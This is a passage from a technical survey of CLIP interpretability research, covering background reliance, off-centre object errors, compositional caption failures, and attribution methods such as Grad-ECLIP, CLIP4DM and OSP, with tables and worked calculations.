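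| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Shrinking the object increased models' reliance on the background more than any other change. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the share of all pictures with background-driven errors rose from 7.5% to about 25%. Changing the viewpoint lowered this model's accuracy almost as much as shrinking the object did, to 26.1%, but only 16.8% of its errors were background-driven. The model apparently still focused on the object but no longer recognized it from the new angle.

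The DFN-trained ViT-H/14 had the highest average accuracy across all the changes, at 56.8%. But size alone didn't reduce reliance on the background. Background-driven errors affected 6.8% of pictures for both the bigG model and the much smaller ViT-L/14 trained on the same data.

Agarwal and colleagues' poster reports that models with smaller patches consistently depend less on the background. That holds for the two DataComp models, but not for OpenAI's. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has larger patches than its ViT-B/16, but it had a lower share of background-driven errors in seven of COVAR's eight sets of pictures, all except the set with smaller objects.

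The paper also credits curated training data with reducing reliance on the background. The maps support this only modestly. For ViT-L/14 with new backgrounds, the background-driven share of errors was 15.7% after training on DataComp and 16.9% after training on LAION. The difference is clearer on CounterAnimal, where Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy drop of 9.4 points for the DataComp version and 16.0 for the LAION version.

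### What in the background matters?

A map can show that CLIP used the water but not whether it responded to waves, wet rocks or the colour blue. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, studied the contents of the class token's final vector instead of the location of the evidence. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few components from a large set. In this case it used 64 of 30,000 components for each picture. They labelled each component according to the images that activated it most. With a_j for the activation of component j, they estimated its contribution to the matching score S as

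$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}$$

The method flags a component for inspection if it contributes far more to a test picture than it usually does for the picture's class. Dreyer and colleagues found hundreds of components with unexpected importance, including some that reflected spurious correlations. Matching with captions was less vulnerable to such correlations than a linear classifier trained on the image vectors. In a study of skin lesions, a linear classifier relied on background features, and correcting this made it more robust. These results suggest that some reliance on the background comes from the linear classifier rather than CLIP's image encoder.

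### Objects away from the centre

The position of an object also affects whether CLIP recognizes it. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* with 418 photographs from the What'sUp dataset, which show a small object on, under or beside a table or chair. They counted the object as central in the 105 photographs where it was on the furniture and as off-centre in the other 313. For each photograph, the model chose among four captions, which named the small object, the furniture, both (the correct answer) or something else.

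All 17 models tested did worse on the off-centre photographs, by 17.5 to 56.0 points. The table shows the accuracy of five of them in percent, and the last two columns show the effects of two remedies.

| Model | Central | Off-centre | Off-centre, red boxes | Off-centre, redistributed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 49.2 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
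| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 23.3 | 25.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 48.9 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 89.5 | 33.5 | 73.5 | – |

Random guessing would score 25%, so OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 did worse than chance on off-centre objects. In the paper's main example, CLIP correctly chose "a pot and a chair" when the pot was on the chair, but chose "a chair" when the pot was off to the side.

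Chew and colleagues also built an artificial dataset, GRID, to control for object size and context. They placed a small picture of one object either in the middle of a textured background or near its edge. With the smallest objects, four models averaged 25.5% accuracy when the object was in the middle and 22.1% when it was near the edge. On What'sUp, the same models had an average gap of 36.3 points.

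Accuracy on these tiny objects was low at every position, which leaves less room for a gap. But GRID also has no second object, whereas What'sUp images with an off-centre pot have a chair in the middle. Much of the larger gap in What'sUp may come from the chair drawing the model away from the pot, rather than from position alone. If so, the model is most likely to miss a caption's subject when it is near the edge and another object is in the centre.

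### Where does the off-centre object get lost?

To find the cause, Chew and colleagues first used SpLiCE, a method that approximates an image vector x as a weighted sum of the text vectors for many words. With these text vectors as the columns of C, it chooses nonnegative weights w that minimize

$$\lVert Cw-x\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The second term penalizes large weights, so most weights become zero. For a picture of a dog on a table, "table" had a weight of 0.121 and "dog" 0.034. When the dog was off-centre, "dog" was no longer among the top words. Chew and colleagues say the concept vanished from the image vector, but it may only have weakened, because the penalty can turn a small weight into exactly zero.

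They then examined attention maps from the last layer. In their example, the class token attended mainly to the table in the middle, while patch tokens also attended to a bottle and an electrical socket elsewhere. They conclude that the encoder has information about the off-centre objects but loses it when the class token combines the patches. These maps are only examples, and attention weights don't show how much each patch contributes.

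The two remedies test this explanation without retraining the model. For visual prompting, an object detector finds the objects and the researchers draw red boxes around them. Across the 17 models, the boxes raised off-centre accuracy by an average of 7.7 points but lowered central accuracy from 70.1% to 63.2%. The effect ranged from a gain of 40.0 points for one EVA02 model to a loss of 10.1 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The boxes change the image before it enters the encoder, so even a large improvement doesn't show which step had lost the object.

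The other remedy changes only the last layer. It sets the class token's attention to itself to zero and scales up its attention to the patches so that the weights again add up to one. With a_j for the original weight on patch j, the new weight is

$$\tilde a_j=\frac{a_j}{\sum_k a_k}$$

where the sum covers only the patches. This raised off-centre accuracy in all four models that Chew and colleagues tried, by an average of 8.9 points. The last layer's patch tokens must therefore still hold useful information about off-centre objects. This supports the view that some of it gets lost on the way to the class token.

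It is weaker evidence that the class token's focus on the centre causes the loss. Suppose the class token gives weights of 0.5 to itself, 0.4 to the table in the middle and 0.1 to the dog near the edge. Redistributing its own 0.5 in proportion to the other weights gives the table 0.8 and the dog 0.2. Both weights double, so the table still gets four times as much as the dog.

The results fit this calculation. Central accuracy also rose, by an average of 4.6 points, and the gap between central and off-centre photographs shrank only from 36.3 to 32.0 points. On GRID's smallest objects, the gap barely changed, from 3.45 to 3.43 points. The remedy seems to help CLIP use patches in general rather than correct a preference for the centre. A more direct test would move some attention from central patches to outer ones while leaving the class token's attention to itself unchanged.

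The preference may begin in training, since photographers often put their subject in the middle. Chew and colleagues suggest preventing it with stronger image augmentation or a training objective that doesn't depend on position. The class token can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, which doesn't have one, also did worse on off-centre photographs (69.6%) than on central ones (97.1%).

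## What do the maps show when the model misreads the caption?

A picture shows an orange square and a blue triangle. CLIP has to choose between the captions "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". Both contain the same colours and shapes, so CLIP has to register which colour goes with which shape. It often fails at tasks of this kind.

Maps for the two captions will probably look almost the same, with both shapes highlighted. Let t₁ and t₂ be the two text vectors, u their average and b half their difference, so that t₁ = u + b and t₂ = u − b. With v for the image vector, the scores are

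$$v\cdot t_1=v\cdot u+v\cdot b,\qquad v\cdot t_2=v\cdot u-v\cdot b$$

If the image embedding is v and the two caption embeddings are u + b and u − b, u is what the captions share and only v·b affects the model's choice between them. When v·u is 0.300 and v·b is 0.002, the captions score 0.302 and 0.298, so more than 99% of the winning score comes from the shared part. A map of one caption's score therefore mostly reflects that shared part. Subtracting one caption's map from the other's would come closer to explaining the choice.

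Even then, the difference could be small because the text encoder barely distinguishes the captions, or because it distinguishes them in a way that the image vector doesn't match. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) cites a recent analysis that supports the second explanation. The analysis suggests that each encoder may hold information about which attribute belongs to which object, but that the cosine doesn't reliably reflect it.

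### Do the maps of separate words add up?

Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP to study how CLIP combines words. They chose 60 COCO images and gave each one a base word, such as "horse", a second word that fitted the picture ("young") and one that didn't ("white"). They used half the images to test adjectives with nouns, and the other half to test verbs with nouns. They then compared the map for a phrase like "young horse" with the maps for its two words, combined in three ways. The table gives the average cosine similarity.

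| Combination of word maps | Adjective and noun, matched | Verb and noun, matched | Adjective and noun, mismatched | Verb and noun, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Maximum of the two | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| Multiplied | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.581 | 0.540 |

Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP separates a phrase into words, attends to each word and combines the results. When the phrase was "white horse" but none of the horses in the picture were white, the map still highlighted the horses.

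The high similarities are weaker evidence than they look because Grad-ECLIP's maps have no negative values, so any two maps that cover the same horse will have a high cosine. Taking the maximum also worked almost as well as adding. The low similarities for multiplication are more informative because they suggest the maps aren't limited to places that fit both words.

Adding each word's values can also produce a correct map without any link between the words. In one example, CLIP's map for "toy" highlighted three toys, and including a colour made the right toy stand out. If "toy" gives each toy a value of 0.5 and "red" gives the red one another 0.5, the red toy reaches 1.0 and the others stay at 0.5. Adding fails for the square and the triangle because both captions contain "orange", "blue", "square" and "triangle", which makes the sums identical.

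This experiment suggests that Grad-ECLIP's map for a short phrase is nearly the sum of its words' maps, but it doesn't show that CLIP treats captions as unordered words. Zhao and colleagues never changed the word order, and a similarity of 0.975 still allows a small difference like b. The matching scores also fit simple addition less well than the maps do. A mismatched word's score explained only 11% of the variation in the phrase's score, compared with 61% for matched words.

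### Colours, positions and abstract words

CLIP seems to recognize some attributes better than others. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 50 images from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders. They made maps for phrases such as "red object" and compared each map with outlines of the matching objects. The average cosine similarity between maps and outlines was 0.67 for colour, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for location.

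Object area may explain part of this ranking, since even a uniform map scores higher when the objects cover more of the image. The result for location has better support, because adding "left" to "sphere" didn't change the similarity at all. If adding "left" doesn't change CLIP's score either, that would explain why the model confuses captions that differ only in position. Comparing the scores for "left sphere" and "right sphere" would test this.

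The researchers also made Grad-ECLIP maps over the words of COCO captions. For the 1,000 most frequent words, they compared each word's average importance with human ratings of its concreteness on a scale from 1 to 5. More concrete words tended to be more important, and concreteness explained about 32% of the variation in importance.

Zhao and colleagues argue that word frequency in training doesn't explain why CLIP gives concrete words more importance, since they found no obvious relationship between importance and frequency. But they counted frequency in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages rather than image captions, so the check is weak. Part of speech could also explain much of the pattern, because nouns are usually concrete and prepositions usually aren't.

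### Object words and relation words

*Interpretable Composition Attribution Enhancement for Visio-linguistic Compositional Understanding* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares the attribution given to different types of words. With GAME, the average attribution was 0.244 for object words and 0.111 for relation words such as "underneath". Three other methods, based on attention weights, gradients and word replacement, also gave object words higher values.

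They suspected that this imbalance causes CLIP's errors, so they added a loss that penalizes it during fine-tuning:

$$L=L_{\text{contrastive}}+\lambda\,\max(A_{\text{obj}}-A_{\text{comp}},\,0)$$

A_obj is the average attribution to a caption's object words, and A_comp is the average for its relation and attribute words. The extra loss term is zero when A_comp is at least as high as A_obj. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on about 110,000 COCO pairs, with a control that used only the contrastive loss.

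The table shows percent accuracy on two tests. In ARO, the model chooses between a correct caption and one with swapped words. Each Winoground example has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. To get an example right, the model must choose the correct caption for each image and the correct image for each caption.

| Model | ARO, relations | ARO, attributes | Winoground |
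|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 58.7 | 62.7 | 9.4 |
| Contrastive loss only | 64.7 | 66.3 | 5.5 |
| Extra loss, using attention | 69.8 | 65.3 | 8.0 |
| Extra loss, using GAME | 71.0 | 65.3 | 6.8 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

The improvement on ARO's relations is good evidence that the imbalance contributes to the errors, because the control had the same training data. But the imbalance can't be the whole cause, since every version remained below chance and below the original CLIP on Winoground. Training with the attribution loss alone didn't help either. Average accuracy on five tests was 65.6%, compared with 65.8% for the original model, 68.4% with the contrastive loss alone and 70.3% with both losses.

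Putting more weight on a relation word isn't enough for a model to determine who does what. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the captions are "the cat is touching the elephant" and "the elephant is touching the cat". After the new training, the maps show more emphasis on "touching" and on the place where the animals meet. But both captions contain "touching" and describe contact at that place, so the model still has to use the order of the nouns to tell the captions apart.

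### When "pot behind dog" highlights the dog

*Investigating Compositional Challenges in Vision-Language Models for Visual Grounding* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues) tests whether maps follow the structure of a phrase. Its dataset, ARPGrounding, has 11,425 samples, each with two objects in one picture and a phrase for each object. Some pairs of phrases differ in an attribute, such as "brown dog" and "black dog". Others differ in how an object relates to its surroundings. In the "priority" group, both phrases name the same two objects but have different subjects, as in "pot behind dog" and "dog in front of pot".

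The researchers made maps by multiplying attention weights by their gradients. With H₀ and H₁ for the two maps and B₀ and B₁ for the correct boxes, a sample counts as correct only if

$$\overline{H_0}(B_0)>\overline{H_0}(B_1)\quad\text{and}\quad\overline{H_1}(B_1)>\overline{H_1}(B_0)$$

where the bar means the average value inside a box. Random maps would pass 25% of the time. CLIP passed 42.8% of the attribute samples, 9.2% of the relation samples and 11.2% of the priority samples.

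A result so far below chance suggests that the two maps are usually brighter on the same object. If the dog is brighter than the pot for both phrases, the first comparison fails and the second succeeds, so the sample counts as wrong. A model that always did this would score zero. Zeng and colleagues also found that CLIP's maps were brighter on particular objects in common pairs, whichever object was the subject. Nearly additive maps would do the same, since both phrases contain "pot" and "dog".

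The failure is that the map barely changes when the caption's subject changes. A bright dog in one map isn't an error in itself, since the caption names the dog. The similarity between the maps also doesn't prove that CLIP would choose the wrong caption, because small differences between them can still decide a match.

Better caption matching doesn't necessarily produce better maps. Two models, TSVLC and DAC, were trained to improve caption matching, but their maps did no better overall than CLIP's, scoring 11.2% and 8.7% on the priority samples.

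Zeng and colleagues then trained CLIP to produce different maps for descriptions of different objects. Their loss multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel and averages the result, so it is high when both maps highlight the same place. Training with this loss raised the priority score to 21.3%, while ordinary contrastive training on the same data lowered it to 6.7%. But the loss trains the maps directly, so better maps are weak evidence that the model understands "behind".

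### Large objects and early words

Some misreadings come from biases that have little to do with the caption's meaning. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) made pictures of two to five computer-generated objects, controlling the size of each, and compared each picture's image vector with the vectors for pictures of single objects. When a picture had one large object and three small ones, its closest match in OpenAI's CLIP was the picture of the large object 65.2% of the time.

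They did the same with captions such as "pizza and apple and desk". For captions with four objects, the closest single-object caption was the one for the first object 50.3% of the time and the one for the last object only 6.8% of the time.

The text encoder's one-way attention doesn't seem to cause the preference for the first object, since a CLIP model with two-way attention also showed it. Two sentence encoders trained only on text chose the last object most often. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that CLIP's text encoder learns the preference from the image encoder. In a sample of 200,000 web images, captions tended to mention the largest object early, and the preference grew as a CLIP model saw more training data. These findings fit the explanation, but the researchers didn't train a model on reordered captions to test it.

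To test how this affects matching, researchers replaced one object in each caption with an object that wasn't in the picture. When the incorrect caption began with the wrong object and the correct caption began with the largest object, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 99.6% of the time on artificial pictures. When those objects came last in their captions, accuracy fell to 52.2%. On COCO photographs, it fell from 63.5% to 26.4%. The experiment moved both objects at once, so it can't separate the effects of size and word order.

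A map only partly explains these errors. In 8,000 pictures with one large and two small objects, the class token gave the large object more total attention. This would happen even if every patch received the same weight, because a large object covers more patches. An image map also can't show that a word mattered less because it came late in the caption, since that requires attributions to the words.

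### Why a wrong detail can raise the score

For a picture of a dog with no skateboard, "a dog on a skateboard" should score lower than "a dog". Kargi and colleagues call a correct description with one plausible but wrong addition a half-truth. They used a language model to split captions into objects and relations and to write wrong versions of each part. They added one wrong part to a short correct description and checked the final examples by hand.

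In 509 comparisons from COCO, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored the correct shorter description higher than a longer one with an added error only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The rate was 40.2% when the error was a wrong object and 27.8% when it was a wrong relation.

A simple model of the text encoder shows how this can happen. Suppose the longer caption's vector is the sum of a vector a for the correct part and a vector d for the addition, scaled back to length one. If a and d each have length one and a cosine of c with each other, the new score is

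$$\frac{v\cdot a+v\cdot d}{\sqrt{2+2c}}$$

Suppose the correct part alone scores 0.25, the wrong detail alone scores 0.21, and c is 0.6. The combined score is 0.46/1.79, or about 0.257, so adding the wrong detail raises the score even though it matches the picture less well. Adding an implausible detail that scores 0.15 would lower the score to about 0.22. CLIP's text encoder is more complicated than this, but the example shows why a plausible error can be harder to reject than an absurd one.

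CLIP may also score longer descriptions higher because they look more like its training captions. A comparison with correct additions of the same length would help show how much this affects the scores.

Kargi and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to score each part of a caption above a slightly altered version, such as "brown horse" above "white horse". Their model, CS-CLIP, scored the correct description higher in 76.4% of the COCO comparisons. In 58.2% of cases, it ranked a correct longer description first, the short description second and the half-truth last, so it wasn't simply scoring shorter text higher.

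If a caption correctly mentions a dog but gets another detail wrong, the map would probably highlight the dog. The map would then look like a good explanation of the caption and could easily hide the error.

### Finding the word that doesn't fit

Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, use negative attributions to find such errors. Their method, CLIP4DM, starts from GAME's map over the words but keeps the negative products that GAME discards. It also averages the last three layers of the text encoder:

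$$R=\frac13\sum_{l=L-2}^{L}\text{mean over heads of }\big(\nabla A_l\odot A_l\big)$$

GAME multiplies the layers together, which here would turn two negative values into a positive one. The end-of-text token's row of R gives a value for each text token, and CLIP4DM averages the values of tokens that belong to the same word. A word with a value below a small negative threshold counts as a mismatch. For a picture paired with "A man riding snowboard down a snow covered slope", CLIP4DM correctly identified "snowboard" as the wrong word.

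Nam and colleagues tested the method on FOIL, which replaces one noun in a COCO caption with a similar one, and on nocaps-FOIL, which covers more kinds of objects. They compared it with CHAIR, which uses human labels of the objects in a picture, and ALOHa, which uses an object detector and other captions of the same picture. The table shows how often each method identified the replaced noun.

| Method | FOIL | nocaps-FOIL |
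|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 79.0% | 14.4% |
| ALOHa | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| CLIP4DM, ViT-B/32 | 73.2% | 60.3% |
| CLIP4DM, ViT-H/14 | 83.6% | 71.6% |

CLIP4DM was also about 44 times as fast as ALOHa. These results are strong for a method that needs no extra training, and they show that CLIP often detects a wrong noun even when a single score doesn't reveal it.

A more direct test is to remove each word in turn and see which removal raises the score most. On nocaps-FOIL, Nam and colleagues identified the incorrect word only 56.6% of the time this way, compared with 71.6% for CLIP4DM. The half-truth example suggests one reason. Removing the incorrect detail would lower the score from 0.257 to 0.25, so the removal test would miss it. But reducing the detail's weight from 1 to 0.9 would raise the score to 0.258. The gradient is therefore negative, so CLIP4DM could catch the error.

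A negative value is useful evidence of a mismatch, as it was with the hard negative captions, but it doesn't show that the caption would score higher without the word.

CLIP4DM also shares CLIP's weaknesses. In a test with computer-generated pictures and the prompts that produced them, it found 34% of the wrong nouns, but only 13% of the wrong prepositions and 8% of the wrong numbers. If CLIP's score hardly responds to "behind", its gradient gives little indication of whether that word is wrong, so a word may be wrong without having a negative value.

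### Maps for something that isn't there

A map can also mislead when the caption names an absent object. In an example from Bilgiç and colleagues, the ordinary maps for "sheep" highlighted the animals in a photograph of a horse and a dog. Their method, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), removes what the text vectors share.

OSP compares the target word with a list of related words. In the main version, a language model supplies 40 of them: 15 that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same scenes, and 10 broader or narrower terms. The method finds the listed word that is closest to the target and removes their shared direction. It then repeats the search with what remains, each time removing everything that the target shares with the words chosen so far. For a single related word, the remainder is

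$$r=t_{\text{sheep}}-(t_{\text{sheep}}\cdot t_{\text{horse}})\,t_{\text{horse}}$$

This vector has a dot product of zero with "horse", so whatever the picture shares only with "horse" no longer contributes.

Bilgiç and colleagues tested the method on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. For each photograph, they made one map for an object in the picture and another for an absent object, then measured how much each map overlapped the outlined object. Averaged over nine combinations of model and mapping method, overlap rose from 48.2% to 51.6% for present objects but barely changed for absent ones, from 40.1% to 40.3%.

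On this measure, the cleaned maps found present objects better but highlighted the wrong object no less than before. However, a separate measure of how well the maps distinguish present from absent objects rose from 70.7% to 75.5%, where chance is 50%. The effect varied by method. Overlap for absent objects fell by 1.9 points with GAME on CLIP but rose by 3.3 with another attention-based method.

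In one study, 200 participants were also better at identifying the word behind a map when the researchers had used OSP. This shows that OSP makes the maps easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the maps describe the matching score more accurately.

If CLIP wrongly chooses "sheep", the ordinary map still explains the error better than the cleaned one, as with the "cat" map that highlighted a dog. OSP can even remove background evidence, because its list includes things that often appear in the same scenes. A cleaned map for "boat" might leave out the water even when CLIP relied on it.
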